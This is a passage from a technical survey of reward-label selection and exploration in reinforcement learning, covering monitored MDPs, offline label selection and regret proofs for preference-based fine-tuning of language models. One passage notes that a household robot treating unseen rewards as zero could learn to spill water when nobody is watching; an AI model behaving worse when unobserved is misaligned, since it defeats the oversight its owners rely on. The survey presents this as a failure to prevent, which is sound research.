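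Calculating the value of one more answer doesn't work well either. Suppose one arm has an estimated success rate of 70%, and another has succeeded in 10 of 20 trials. One more success would raise the second arm's rate only to 11/21, or 52%, so no single answer can change the agent's choice. An agent that considers only the next query therefore gives it a value of zero and stops asking, although 20 more answers might reverse the ranking.

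An exact calculation is possible for arms that either succeed or fail, but the number of situations to consider grows as n^(2K) for K arms. With six arms and 10,000 steps, that is about 10⁴⁸. Krueger and colleagues propose a shortcut, the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent pays to see the reward if

c × m < α × L

Here m is the estimated number of queries in a row needed to bring the second-best arm's estimate level with the best one's. L is the reward the agent expects to lose over the remaining steps if it commits now to the arm with the highest estimate, and α is a setting. Suppose c = 2, m = 100 and α = 1, and the expected loss from committing now is 0.05 per step. With 10,000 steps left, L is 500, which is more than the 200 that 100 queries would cost, so the agent queries. With 3,000 steps left, L is 150, so it stops querying.

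In simulations with query costs of 2 and 50, the heuristic never quite beat the other rules, but it was more reliable across the two costs. Some of the other rules ignored the query cost and sometimes did badly as a result.

### Tasks with more than one state

Some states are never worth querying, because the agent passes through them whatever it does. The starting position in chess occurs once per game, so its reward can't affect which moves are best. Krueger and colleagues built a test of this using a Y-shaped map with a long stem, where only the two states at the tips are worth querying. Choosing states by how often the agent visits them would waste most of the labels on the stem.

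They compared two ways to decide how many times to ask about each state. One simulates whole training runs in environments drawn from the agent's current beliefs, and picks a single number of queries to use for every state. The other sets a separate number for each state and action:

N(s, a) = k × E × VOI(s, a) / c

E is the number of episodes left, k is a setting, and VOI is the value of knowing that reward exactly. In the corridor example, with 100 episodes left, c = 10 and k = 1, the agent may ask about the right corridor up to 100 × 0.4 / 10 = 4 times. It never asks about the left corridor or the far room.

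The second rule did better on the Y-shaped map because it didn't ask about the stem. On a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, it collected more reward but did worse overall once the cost of its queries was subtracted. It also asked relatively little in early episodes, when answers are most useful. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of sampled environments behind each estimate, since even a valuable label makes no difference in many of them. Never asking did surprisingly well on the chain when queries were expensive. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

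Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, address the short-sightedness by treating the agent's beliefs about the rewards as part of the state. Asking is then an action that leads to a state with better beliefs, and a tree search can look several queries ahead. They also give a counterpart to the Y-shaped map, called Early Fork, in which the agent commits to a branch at the start. All the later rewards affect that choice, so the agent should ask about all of them. The usefulness of a query depends on whether the state's reward affects a decision, and the agent has to know how the states connect to work that out. How often a policy visits a state doesn't distinguish the two maps.

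These methods assume that it does know. Krueger and colleagues think it would be hard to estimate the value of information, or even learn to skip unavoidable states, without a model of the environment. Standard policy-gradient methods such as PPO don't have one. The formula for N(s, a) also leaves out the cost of reaching a state. This cost is only 0.4 in the corridor example, but it could be far more than c on a long chain.

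### Rewards that are visible only some of the time

Paying for a reward label doesn't guarantee getting one. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that learns from its owner and from sensors around the home. If it spills water while the owner is out, it gets no feedback, even though the spill is just as bad.

Their framework adds a second process, the monitor, to the usual environment. The monitor determines whether the agent sees the reward, and it has its own states, actions and rewards, which can be negative. The agent might have to walk to a room with a sensor, wait for the owner to come home, or ask and get no reply. The agent tries to maximize the sum of the monitor's rewards and the environment's rewards, including those from the environment that it can't see.

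A missing reward is therefore different from a reward of zero. A robot that treats them the same could learn that it is fine to spill water when nobody is looking. Keeping the monitor separate from the environment lets the robot learn that spilling is bad while its owner is there and avoid spilling when the owner is away. The robot can also plan to try unfamiliar actions when someone is around to judge them.

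Optimistic exploration can fail completely in this setting. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right. The agent starts next to the small coin. It can see a coin's value only if it first pushes a button, which gives it a negative reward.

An optimistic agent assumes that anything unknown is as good as possible and tries it. This usually works, because a disappointing reward lowers the agent's estimate and sends it elsewhere. But if the agent takes the left coin without pushing the button, it sees no reward, so its estimate doesn't change. Both coins still look equally good and the left one is closer, so it goes left every time. It never pushes the button, because doing so carries a known penalty and doesn't make any plan look better. Thompson sampling also fails if pushing the button is a bad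 move under every reward function the agent considers possible.

Parisi and colleagues' solution is to separate exploration from the estimated rewards. At each step t, their agent does the following:

1. It finds the combination of state and action it has tried least often, and calls the number of tries N.
2. If log(t) / N is above a threshold, it heads for that combination.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimated value.

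The state includes the monitor, so picking up a coin with the button on counts separately from picking it up with the button off. The agent therefore has to push the button sooner or later. It learns how to reach each combination as quickly as possible. The learning signal is whether it got there, which is always visible.

With a threshold of 1, the agent explores at step 1,000 if it has tried anything fewer than 7 times, and at step 1,000,000 if it has tried anything fewer than 14 times. The share of time it spends exploring therefore falls towards zero, although the agent never stops exploring. Parisi and colleagues prove that the agent eventually learns the best policy if it can reach every state from every other and each reward is visible in at least one situation.

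The experiments used small grid tasks with five kinds of monitor and 100 trials per set-up. One monitor hid non-zero rewards half the time, and another charged 0.2 per request. Only the proposed method found the best policy in the vast majority of trials with every monitor. Hiding rewards at random was enough to make the optimistic agent settle on a bad policy.

This is good evidence that an agent shouldn't rely on its reward estimates to decide where to look for rewards. The method is less helpful for selecting high-impact states, because it visits everything about equally often, which is feasible in a small grid but not in a video game or a conversation. Parisi and colleagues also designed it for off-policy learners, which can learn the best policy from exploratory behaviour.

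### Rewards that nobody will ever see

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that every reward is visible in some situation. For example, a human supervisor may never work in the evening. The paper's agent assumes the worst about any reward it has never seen. If one path leads to gold, another to a snake, and a third to something the agent can never observe, it takes the gold, even though the third path might hold more treasure.

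Pessimism alone would recreate the hot stove effect, because the agent would avoid every unfamiliar state and never find out that it was wrong. The method therefore runs two kinds of episodes. In "optimize" episodes, the agent acts on its pessimistic estimates. In "observe" episodes, it ignores the rewards and earns a bonus for trying actions whose reward it has never seen. After n failed attempts to see a reward, the main part of the bonus is

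1 − exp(−β / n)

This is an upper estimate of the chance that the next attempt will succeed. With β = 3, the estimate is 95% after one failure, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. The agent keeps looking for rewards that are hard to see but gradually gives up on those that are probably impossible to see. In practice, the number of observe episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes.

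Kazemipour and colleagues prove an upper bound on how many steps the agent follows a policy noticeably worse than the best cautious one. The bound is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the lowest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. If a rater responds to only 5% of requests, the bound is 20 times as high as with a rater who always responds. They also show that, for bandits, no method can essentially improve on this dependence on ρ.

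In one test, some cells of a grid always deducted 10 points, but the agent could never observe the deduction. The method of Parisi and colleagues never corrected its random initial guess about these cells, so the agent kept entering them. With the new method, the agent learned to avoid them, even when the button revealed rewards only 5% of the time. The new method beat the older one on 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and tied on the other five. When the researchers told the agent in advance how the monitor worked, it needed 30% fewer steps. A project that uses human raters could similarly give the agent the raters' schedule instead of making it learn when they are available.

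All of these agents store a separate table entry for each state, so they can't apply what they learn in one state to another. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) replaced the tables with neural networks. Their simulated robot gets 1 point for watering a dry plant and loses 1 point for watering a wet one. A reward model trained on the visible rewards predicts the missing ones. With this model, the agent often behaved nearly optimally in places where it never saw a reward, which would be impossible with a table.

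The reward model can also generalize wrongly. To guard against this, Mohammedalamen and Bowling train an ensemble of reward models and optimize for the lower predictions. Suppose five models predict rewards of 1, 0.8, 0.5, −0.2 and −1 for watering an unfamiliar plant. The average is 0.22, so an ordinary agent would water it. A cautious agent that uses the average of the two lowest predictions, −0.6, would leave it alone. This is a way to act safely without a label, but it doesn't choose which states to label. A large gap between the two averages might be a good reason to ask a person for a label.

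### Which labels help most when every state is within reach

All the agents above face two problems at once. They have to work out which rewards are worth seeing, and they have to get to them. Chaudhari and colleagues removed the second problem by using a fixed dataset D of recorded behaviour, which lists states, actions and next states but no rewards. The task is to choose a set S of B states to label:

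maximize E[ J(learn(D, S)) ] over all sets S with B states

Here learn(D, S) is the policy that a given training procedure produces from the data and the labels, J is that policy's true expected return, and E is an average over possible datasets.

In the main experiments, the training procedure sets every missing reward to zero and then runs Q-learning on the recordings. The recordings come from an agent that followed an expert policy about half the time and otherwise acted at random. Chaudhari and colleagues compared several selection rules that need no other information:

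- Uniform sampling gives every state the same chance.
- Visitation sampling favours states that are common in the recordings.
- On-policy visitation sampling adds one label at a time, retrains the policy, and favours states that the new policy visits often.
- Guided sampling starts with common states and gradually shifts to those that lead directly to the state with the highest estimated value.

The table gives the average return over 100 runs with 30% of the states labelled. The last column shows the best possible selection of the same size.

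| Task | Uniform | Visitation | On-policy visitation | Guided | Best selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 4.6 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| Tree | 10.3 | 11.8 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 17.8 |
| CliffWalk | −1,275 | −463 | −93 | −370 | −84 |
| FrozenLake | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| TwoRooms | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| TwoRooms with traps | −29 | −47 | −50 | −46 | 1.00 |

No selection rule is best in every environment. On-policy visitation sampling is nearly optimal in CliffWalk but fails in TwoRooms, where uniform sampling does best. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the TwoRooms result to bottleneck states, since the narrow passage between the rooms rarely appears in the recordings.

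However, this can't be the main reason under their training procedure, which already sets missing rewards to zero. The true reward in the passage is also zero, so labelling the passage changes nothing. The only reward in TwoRooms is at the goal, so a selection is useful only if it includes a state where the agent can collect that reward. Chaudhari and colleagues note in an appendix that only states with non-zero rewards need labels in tasks like this.

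The numbers fit this second explanation well. Suppose the agent can enter the goal from two cells, as it could if the goal were in a corner, and a label on either cell is enough. If uniform sampling selects a share p of the states to label, it includes at least one of these cells with probability about 1 − (1 − p)².

| Share of states labelled | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
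| Predicted return | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Measured return | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Each recorded run contains the step into the goal at most once, so sampling states by visit frequency tends to miss that step, just as it misses the passage.

Treating missing rewards as zero also helps to explain the CliffWalk result. In the standard version of this task, each step has a reward of −1 and a fall has a reward of −100, so the return of −1,275 corresponds to about a dozen falls. If the states at the edge have no labels, falling appears to carry no penalty, and the agent walks off the cliff. The new policy then visits the edge often, so on-policy sampling selects it for labelling. In TwoRooms, zero is instead too low for the goal, so the policy doesn't learn to go there and on-policy sampling keeps missing it. As in the corridor example, on-policy learning corrects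 overestimates but preserves underestimates.

The CliffWalk score is also less impressive than it looks. Many of the selections there produce a return of exactly −100, probably because the agent avoids the cliff but runs out of time before reaching the goal. A policy that scores −93 has mostly learned not to fall. Even the best selection scored −84 with 30% of the states labelled, and it reached −13, the score for walking straight to the goal, only with 90% labelled.

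Bottlenecks do matter under a different training procedure, which Chaudhari and colleagues tested in an appendix. It passes value only between labelled states and copies the recorded behaviour everywhere else. The agent then needs an unbroken chain of labels from the goal back through the passage. In TwoRooms, the best selection of 10% of the states gives a return of 0.31, compared with 1.00 under the first procedure. With 30% of the states, the best selection gives 0.95, while uniform sampling gives 0.03. A state's impact therefore depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task.

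Labelling some randomly chosen states first may help protect against risk. In TwoRooms with half the states labelled, an initial batch of random labels raised the return of guided sampling from 0.17 to 0.60. In the Graph task, where every move earns a reward, a batch of the same size lowered the return from 7.1 to 6.5. Random labels are a useful safeguard if the important rewards are rare, but otherwise they waste some of the budget.

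### What the best selections have in common

Finding the best selection with certainty would require training and testing a policy for every possible set of states. There are 1.3 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose 25 of 50 states, so this would take about 120,000 years at 2,000 tests a minute.

The greedy method, which repeatedly adds the state that raises the return most, needs only 50 + 49 + … + 26 = 950 tests for the same problem, or less than half a minute at that speed. It did as well as the best selection in all six small tasks and at every budget. This is encouraging, because a greedy method could easily miss two labels that help greatly but only when used together. However, these tasks may contain few such pairs.

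Chaudhari and colleagues then looked at which states the best selections contained and found three patterns:

- States on the best paths keep the agent on course. In the Graph task, the goal came first, and larger budgets added states along the way to it.
- States near the best paths help the agent recover. In the Tree task, each move goes the wrong way 15% of the time, so an agent has only a 44% chance of making five moves in a row without a slip. It needs to know what to do after one.
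- States with large penalties, such as traps, get labels early so that the policy learns to avoid them.

These patterns are easier to recognize afterwards than to use in advance, since an agent that already knew the best path would hardly need labels. But people often know roughly where success and danger lie, even if they can't write down a reward function. Demonstrations could supply the first pattern, and a safety engineer's list of hazards could supply the third. The second is harder because it depends on which mistakes the policy makes, so on-policy visits should be most informative there.

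The greedy method relies on an evaluator that real projects may lack. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that a project could deploy each trial policy and measure its performance, but choosing 25 states to label would then take 950 deployments. Some of those policies would have learned from very few labels, and in CliffWalk they could repeatedly walk off the cliff.

Searches that test fewer policies lose much of the benefit. An evolutionary search that tests 50 policies did about as well as guided sampling, which tests none. In four simplified Atari games, even a search with 1,000 tests didn't consistently beat guided sampling. With 30% of the states labelled in Seaquest, the search scored 9.2 and guided sampling scored 14.4. An evaluator would make most sense in a simulator, or if the same selection could be reused in many later projects. The best selections carried over to new recordings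 in the small tasks, but those recordings were similar, with the expert in control between 45% and 55% of the time.

### The cost of reaching a state

The results leave out exploration, so they show how useful a label could be if the learner could reach the state without difficulty. In TwoRooms, a label at the goal is enough because the recordings already contain runs through the passage, and Q-learning can propagate the goal's value back along them. An on-policy learner starts without those runs. It has to get through the passage before anyone can label the goal, and a policy-gradient method then has to reach the goal repeatedly to learn from that label. The passage may therefore be a high-impact state for exploration even when a label there is useless.

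Another experiment shows how much the recordings matter. Chaudhari and colleagues made five datasets from the game Breakout, varying the share of steps the expert controlled. The table shows three of them. For the column with 15% of the states labelled, they used guided sampling to choose which states to label.

| Expert's share of steps | Different states in the data | Return, 15% labelled | Return, all labelled |
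|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99,254 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 26,255 | 16.3 | 17.8 |
| 100% | 3,535 | 3.2 | 5.6 |

Labelling every reward couldn't make up for unsuitable data. The random recordings covered the most states but produced a very poor policy, perhaps because they contained too little successful play. The expert recordings contained successful play but few alternatives. An on-policy learner's data may resemble the random recordings early in training and the expert recordings after its policy has settled. Unlike the learners in this experiment, an on-policy learner keeps producing new data. The most important effect of an early label may be to change what the agent does next, which can't be measured with a fixed dataset.

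A selection rule for on-policy learning would therefore have to consider how many runs it takes to reach a state, or how much reward is lost by forcing the agent there, as well as the price of the label. In the corridor example, waiting for the agent to go right by itself takes 100 runs on average, while forcing it right gives up only 0.4 in expected reward. The reward model can train on the label from the forced run. But PPO can't treat that run as ordinary on-policy experience, because the current policy didn't choose to go right. The policy still has to learn from its own rare right turns, unless the training procedure corrects for the forced one.

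## Proofs about where to collect comparisons

A proof covers every task that meets its assumptions, including the least favourable one, while an experiment tests a selection rule on only a few. A proof can therefore show that a way of collecting comparisons will sometimes fail however carefully someone tunes it. Most of the proofs below are about language models, and they usually treat a whole response as a single action, which makes the task a bandit with one arm for each possible response.

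The usual measure of success is regret, the total loss from not having used the best policy from the start:

regret after T rounds = Σₜ [J(π*) − J(πₜ)]

J measures how good a policy is, π* is the best policy, and πₜ is the policy in round t. If regret grows in proportion to T, the policy isn't improving. If it grows as √T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

For language models, J includes the penalty for moving away from the starting model, called the reference model:

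J(π) = average reward − β × average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Both averages are over the policy's own responses y. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β), where r(y) is its reward. A small β lets the policy move far from the reference model. Li and Yan (2025) note in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that InstructGPT worked best with a β of about 0.01 to 0.02.

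Several of the proofs concern direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the best policy to solve for the reward, and treats β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) as the policy's implied reward for y. It then adjusts the policy until these implied rewards fit people's comparisons. Online DPO repeats this with new pairs of responses from the current policy.

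### When the better response almost never comes up

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025) proves that online DPO can fail with only two possible responses. The better response has a reward of 1 and the worse one has a reward of 0.5. The reference model gives the better response with probability ε = exp(−1/(8β)).

| β | Chance of the better response | Rounds for which the proof applies |
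|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8% | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.2% | 259 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004% | 134,000 |

Always giving the better response would raise the reward by 0.5 and incur a penalty of β × log(1/ε) = 0.125, so the better response is worth learning at every β in the table. A smaller β makes rarer responses worth learning, and these take longer to find by chance.

At β = 0.01, nearly every round compares the worse response with itself. Any policy predicts a 50% chance for such a pair, so the rater's answer gives no reason to change the policy, and online DPO can stay at the reference model. The chance that all 134,000 rounds compare the worse response with itself is about 37%. When the better response does appear beside the worse one, the rater prefers it only 62% of the time, so a single comparison may still favor the worse response.

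The responses in this example are all on-policy, so on-policy queries alone can't guarantee success. QPA's contrary ablation used tasks where small improvements led towards the goal, whereas this example has no intermediate responses between the two. A better reference model doesn't remove the problem in general either. In another proof, Xie and colleagues take any reference model and give the only good reward to its least likely response.

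### Pushing the policy towards unfamiliar responses

Exploratory preference optimization (XPO), the remedy that Xie and colleagues propose, makes two changes to online DPO. Each comparison pairs a response from the current policy with one from the reference model, and the update adds one term:

minimize (DPO loss) + α × Σᵢ log π(ỹᵢ)

The ỹᵢ are the responses sampled from the reference model so far, and α sets the strength of the term. Minimizing the term lowers the probability of these responses, which leaves more for others. This is a form of optimism, because the policy acts as if responses that nobody has judged might be good.

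The proof for the two-response example has only two candidate policies, the reference model and the best policy. After one comparison of the worse response with itself, both policies fit the data equally well, so the added term breaks the tie in favour of the best policy. The next round therefore almost certainly compares the two different responses.

Xie and colleagues prove a limit on the comparisons XPO needs to come within a gap g of the best policy. Leaving out smaller factors, it is

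comparisons needed ≈ C × log(number of candidate policies) × e^(4R) / g²

R is the range of possible rewards. The coverability C measures how many distinct kinds of behaviour the candidate policies contain. C is at most K when there are K possible responses, so it is at most 2 in the example, even though the reference model gives the better response only once in 268,000 tries.

The proof splits the policy's loss into two parts. The first depends on whether the policy's implied rewards underestimate what the best policy could achieve, and the optimistic term keeps this part small. The second is the error in the implied rewards for the policy's current responses. This error can be large only when the policy moves to responses unlike those already compared, and C limits how often this happens.

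The factor e^(4R) is a serious weakness because it grows from about 55 when rewards range from 0 to 1 to about 485 million when they range from 0 to 5. It arises because a rater who almost always prefers one response reveals very little about how much better it is. Xie and colleagues call an exponential dependence on R an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model, and they report no experiments.

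### Choosing the other response in the pair

Li and Yan show that optimism can fail if the comparisons don't test what the algorithm is optimistic about. They first examine VPO, a method published at the same time as XPO. VPO favours responses that might be much better than a fixed set of baseline responses, but it draws both responses in each comparison from the current policy.

In their example, one response has a reward of 1 and two have a reward of 0. The reference model produces each a third of the time, and the baseline consists mainly of the good response. The first pair has a 44% chance of missing the good response. If it does, VPO estimates the two bad responses optimistically relative to the good one, so it keeps comparing them with each other, which gives no information about how they compare with the good one. With a maximum reward of 1 and β = 0.05, the proof gives at least a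 16% chance that this lasts for 240 million rounds. Sampling from the reference model would have compared the good response with a bad one in 44% of rounds, so misdirected optimism can be much worse than passive exploration.

XPO avoids this by comparing a new response with one from the reference model, but a fixed opponent can be too weak. Suppose the reference model almost always gives a response with a reward of 0, and two rare responses have rewards of 10 and 8. The first loses to the usual response about once in 22,000 comparisons and the second about once in 3,000, so it takes thousands of comparisons to tell them apart. If the rater compared the two directly, the better one would win 88% of the time.

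Li and Yan prove that such a method can split its responses evenly between the two for a period that grows exponentially with the reward range, if the good responses are rare enough under the reference model. Their theorem guarantees only a 1 in 64 chance of this failure and a loss of at least 0.01 per round, although an even split between rewards of 10 and 8 loses about 1 when β is small. The result is consistent with XPO's guarantee, which allows for an exponentially long wait.

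Li and Yan's solution is to let the opponent improve. Each round compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and the optimistic term measures possible gains relative to the current policy. Both responses come from recent policies, so the queries are close to on-policy. Regret then grows at most as

T^((β + 1) / (β + 2))

This is √T when β = 0 and T^(2/3) when β = 1. If the reference model gives a good response 10,000 times less often than a bad one, the main term rises by a factor of 10,000^β, which is only about 1.1 at β = 0.01. The bound is also polynomial in the reward range, so exponential dependence can be avoided in this setting. Li and Yan conjecture that avoiding it requires slower progress as β grows.

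In the proof, each comparison either confirms or corrects the estimated difference between two responses, and no pair can need correcting too many times. That requires counting pairs, so the bound also grows polynomially with the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ responses of ten tokens. The result also covers only a bandit without prompts, so it offers no way to apply comparisons made for one prompt to another.

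### Whether the bonus really favours rare responses

Li, Oh and Li (2025) argue in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that the usual theory of exploration bonuses is flawed. In that theory, the bonus favors reward models that make the best achievable J high. They prove that with the usual penalty, this bonus has no effect on the policy. Intuitively, the reward model can collect the bonus by raising every reward by the same amount, which changes neither the predicted comparisons nor the best policy.

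Several other penalties make the bonus favour responses that the reference model already gives often. They keep the policy near the reference model, so the reward model gains most by raising rewards for those responses.

The criticism applies to this general formula more than to the algorithms in use. VPO subtracts the average reward of its baseline responses, so raising all rewards equally gains nothing. If the baseline is the reference model, the same algebra gives XPO's extra term. Li and colleagues classify the bonuses in XPO and VPO as special cases of their own method, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB).

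They define optimism through a slope. The bonus should raise a response's probability more strongly the less often earlier policies have sampled that response. They prove that a family of formulas meets this condition, with the reference model standing in for all earlier policies. One of the simplest is

bonus = −Σ_y π_ref(y) π(y)

This lowers the probability of common responses most. If the policy still equals the reference model and gives three responses with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, the slope against the first is 90 times as steep as the slope against the third.

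But training adjusts the network's scores for the responses rather than their probabilities directly, and the push on a score is also proportional to the response's current probability. In this example, the score of the 9% response gets about eight times as much upward push as that of the 1% response. This weakens the bonus for rare responses, just as it weakens policy gradients for rare actions. Another drawback of using the reference model in place of a record of past samples is that a response that is rare under the reference model still counts as unexplored after people have rejected it many times.

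In tests with a reward model as the rater, GEB's gains on general prompts were small. With a Mistral model, three versions of GEB with the usual penalty beat the base model on 79.7% to 81.0% of prompts, compared with 78.4% for passive exploration and 79.7% for XPO. With a Llama model, the three versions beat it on 74.3% to 75.0% of prompts, compared with 73.1% for passive exploration and 72.4% for XPO.

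Li and colleagues then trained a model on maths problems it had failed to solve in two attempts, and used a program to check the answers. The GEB versions solved an average of about 62% of problems within 16 attempts across three benchmarks, compared with 57% for ordinary DPO. This fits the theory, which predicts the largest gains where good responses are rare.

### Matching the reward loss to the goal

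*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different mismatch. Fitting a reward model reduces errors in predicted preferences, whereas improving J depends on errors in the rewards themselves. The two differ because the Bradley-Terry curve is steep near 50% and flat near 0% and 100%. A small error in the reward difference changes the predicted preference about 5.5 times as much when the two rewards are equal as when they differ by 3. Training on ordinary pairs therefore gives too little weight to reward errors in pairs where one response is much better.

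PILAF corrects this by sampling lopsided pairs more often. Half the time, it draws both responses from the current policy. Otherwise, it draws one from a policy slightly further from the reference model and one from a policy slightly closer to it. For each next token, the scores of these two policies are

further: (1 + β) × current score − β × reference score

closer: (1 − β) × current score + β × reference score

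If the current model scores a token at 2 and the reference model scores it at 1, then with β = 0.1 the new scores are 2.1 and 1.9. The changes are small for one token but add up over a long response.

In the exact version of the method, a pair's sampling probability rises just enough to offset the flattening of the curve. The update on the comparisons then points in the direction that raises J fastest, apart from a second-order error. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues also prove that the remaining gap to the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/n after n labels, if n is large and the model can represent the true reward exactly. These are good reasons to use PILAF, but another rule might still reach the same policy with fewer labels.

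In tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and another reward model as the rater, PILAF had the best (highest) J whether labels came in large batches or at every training step.

| How each pair was chosen | J, large batches | J, every step |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −13.68 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of eight, by implied reward | −13.37 | −6.77 |
| Current policy against reference model, with XPO's loss | −12.80 | −8.96 |
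| PILAF | −12.30 | −6.42 |

With large batches, PILAF matched the other methods' final rewards using about 40% less training and labelling. XPO's approach came second with large batches but last when labels were collected at every step, so its stronger guarantee didn't reliably lead to better results.

PILAF doesn't solve the two-response problem. At the start of training, the current policy equals the reference model, so the implied rewards are all zero and PILAF samples exactly as online DPO does. It makes better use of differences the policy has already learned, but it doesn't favor responses the policy almost never gives.

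### Deciding whether to ask at all

The methods above label every pair they draw. APPO, which Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, propose, asks for a judgment only when its uncertainty about a pair exceeds a threshold. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response, with unknown weights. It also assumes a minimum gap Δ between the best response to any prompt and every worse one. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, Ji and colleagues prove that

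regret ≤ d² / Δ

number of queries ≤ d² / Δ²

Neither bound grows with the number of rounds. Each comparison reduces uncertainty along one direction in the space of features, and there are only d independent directions, so the uncertainty can exceed the threshold only a limited number of times. The threshold is low enough that once APPO stops collecting comparisons, its remaining error is smaller than Δ and can't change which response ranks best.

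The query bound is on the order of 10,000 with 10 features and a gap of 0.1, and 10 billion with 1,000 features and a gap of 0.01. Real responses may have no useful gap, since two answers that differ by one comma can be almost equally good. APPO also draws one response in each pair uniformly from all possible responses. For a language model, a response drawn this way would nearly always be gibberish.

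Ji and colleagues therefore tested a different algorithm, ADPO, which the proof doesn't cover, on a fixed set of response pairs. ADPO uses a human label when the implied rewards of the two responses are close, and otherwise trains on the model's own prediction of which is better. It averaged 59.01 on six benchmarks with 32,000 human labels, while DPO averaged 58.66 with 62,000. But when ADPO skipped the confident pairs instead of using the model's labels for them, it averaged at most 58.50, with up to 43,000 human labels. Most of the benefit therefore came from the model's own labels rather than from choosing which pairs people judged.

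### Exploring first and asking later

In a task with many steps, the agent has to find a way to the important states before anyone can judge them. At the NeurIPS conference in 2022, Kong and Yang, in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, proposed separating the two problems:

1. The agent explores without any reward, with a bonus for states and actions whose consequences are still uncertain. It stores everything it sees.
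2. An algorithm selects stored state-action pairs for a person to label "good" or "bad". It repeatedly picks the pair on which the plausible models of the person's answers disagree most.
3. The agent fits a reward function to the labels and plans a policy from the stored experience.

The choice in step 2 depends on which pairs the algorithm has already selected, but not on people's answers. A team can therefore send out all the questions in one batch. It can also reuse the same exploration for other tasks in the same environment.

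Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of labels needed is at most

H × D² / Δ²

H is the number of steps in an episode, D measures the complexity of the possible reward functions, and Δ is how far the chance of a "good" answer is from 50%. If the person is right 80% of the time, Δ = 0.3. With this Δ, H = 20 and D = 10, the bound is about 22,000 labels.

The proof shows that the total disagreement over the first N selected pairs grows only as D√N, so the average is at most about D/√N. Because the algorithm always picks the pair with the largest remaining disagreement, and that maximum can only fall, the disagreement is below Δ for every stored pair after about D²/Δ² labels. All the plausible models then agree on whether a "good" answer is more likely than a "bad" one.

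Unusually, the bound doesn't grow if the final policy has to be more accurate. The true reward is either 0 or 1, so once every label is correct, the learned reward has no error left to reduce. A more accurate policy requires more exploration instead, and the required number of episodes grows with the inverse square of the error allowed in the policy's return. With graded rewards, a more accurate policy could also require more precise reward estimates.

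In a small simulation, the method needed about 70 labels to come within 0.02 of the best return, compared with about 200 for passive selection. The guarantee in the online setting requires either few states or a simple linear model of the environment with known features. The method is also designed to learn the reward everywhere, so it would collect comparisons about the far room in the corridor example.

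### Letting uncertainty choose the policies

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, explores more selectively. IDRL used it to produce its candidate policies. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agent draws two samples from a distribution over the rewards and how the environment works, and finds the best policy for each. It runs both policies, a person compares the trajectories, and the agent uses the answer to update the distribution. The two policies tend to differ while the agent is unsure, so it explores more, and they become alike as it grows confident.

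In the corridor example, each draw has a 20% chance of making the right corridor look best, so there is a 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% chance that one policy goes left and the other right. The first informative comparison takes about three rounds on average, compared with 50 for passive exploration.

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) adds a starting distribution based on old comparisons. Its algorithm, PSPL, then collects new comparisons only to identify the best policy, regardless of how much reward is lost while learning (the regret). This suits a project that trains in a simulator and needs only the deployed policy to be good. Regret would be the better measure if the agent were dealing with real users while it learned.

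Updating the distribution from answers about whole trajectories is difficult, and keeping an exact distribution over every plausible reward and environment is impractical for a large network. An approximation that wrongly rules out a reward in the right corridor would bring back the self-confirming error the method is supposed to prevent.

### Large networks and long tasks

The most important assumption for on-policy learning is that the policy can respond fully to what the agent has learned. XPO's proof assumes that each update finds the best policy for its objective. Li and Yan use the exact formula for the best policy, and APPO changes the probability of every response, whether or not the model has just produced it. PPO can't do this because it learns only from responses the model has just produced. In the two-response example with β = 0.01, a policy set by the exact formula would switch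 to the better response as soon as the reward model was correct, but PPO would need about 268,000 samples on average before it first produced that response.

DPO avoids this delay because it learns directly from the labelled pair, but its updates aren't exact either. XPO's extra term makes the objective non-convex, so training can settle on a suboptimal solution. Xie and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as β shrinks, which is when deliberate exploration is most useful.

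Several proofs also assume that the candidate policies or reward functions include the correct one. Ackermann and colleagues showed that a reward model too limited to fit everything needs different parameters as the policy changes. The proofs also assume that a response's reward stays the same throughout training, which the virtual-dog experiment calls into question.

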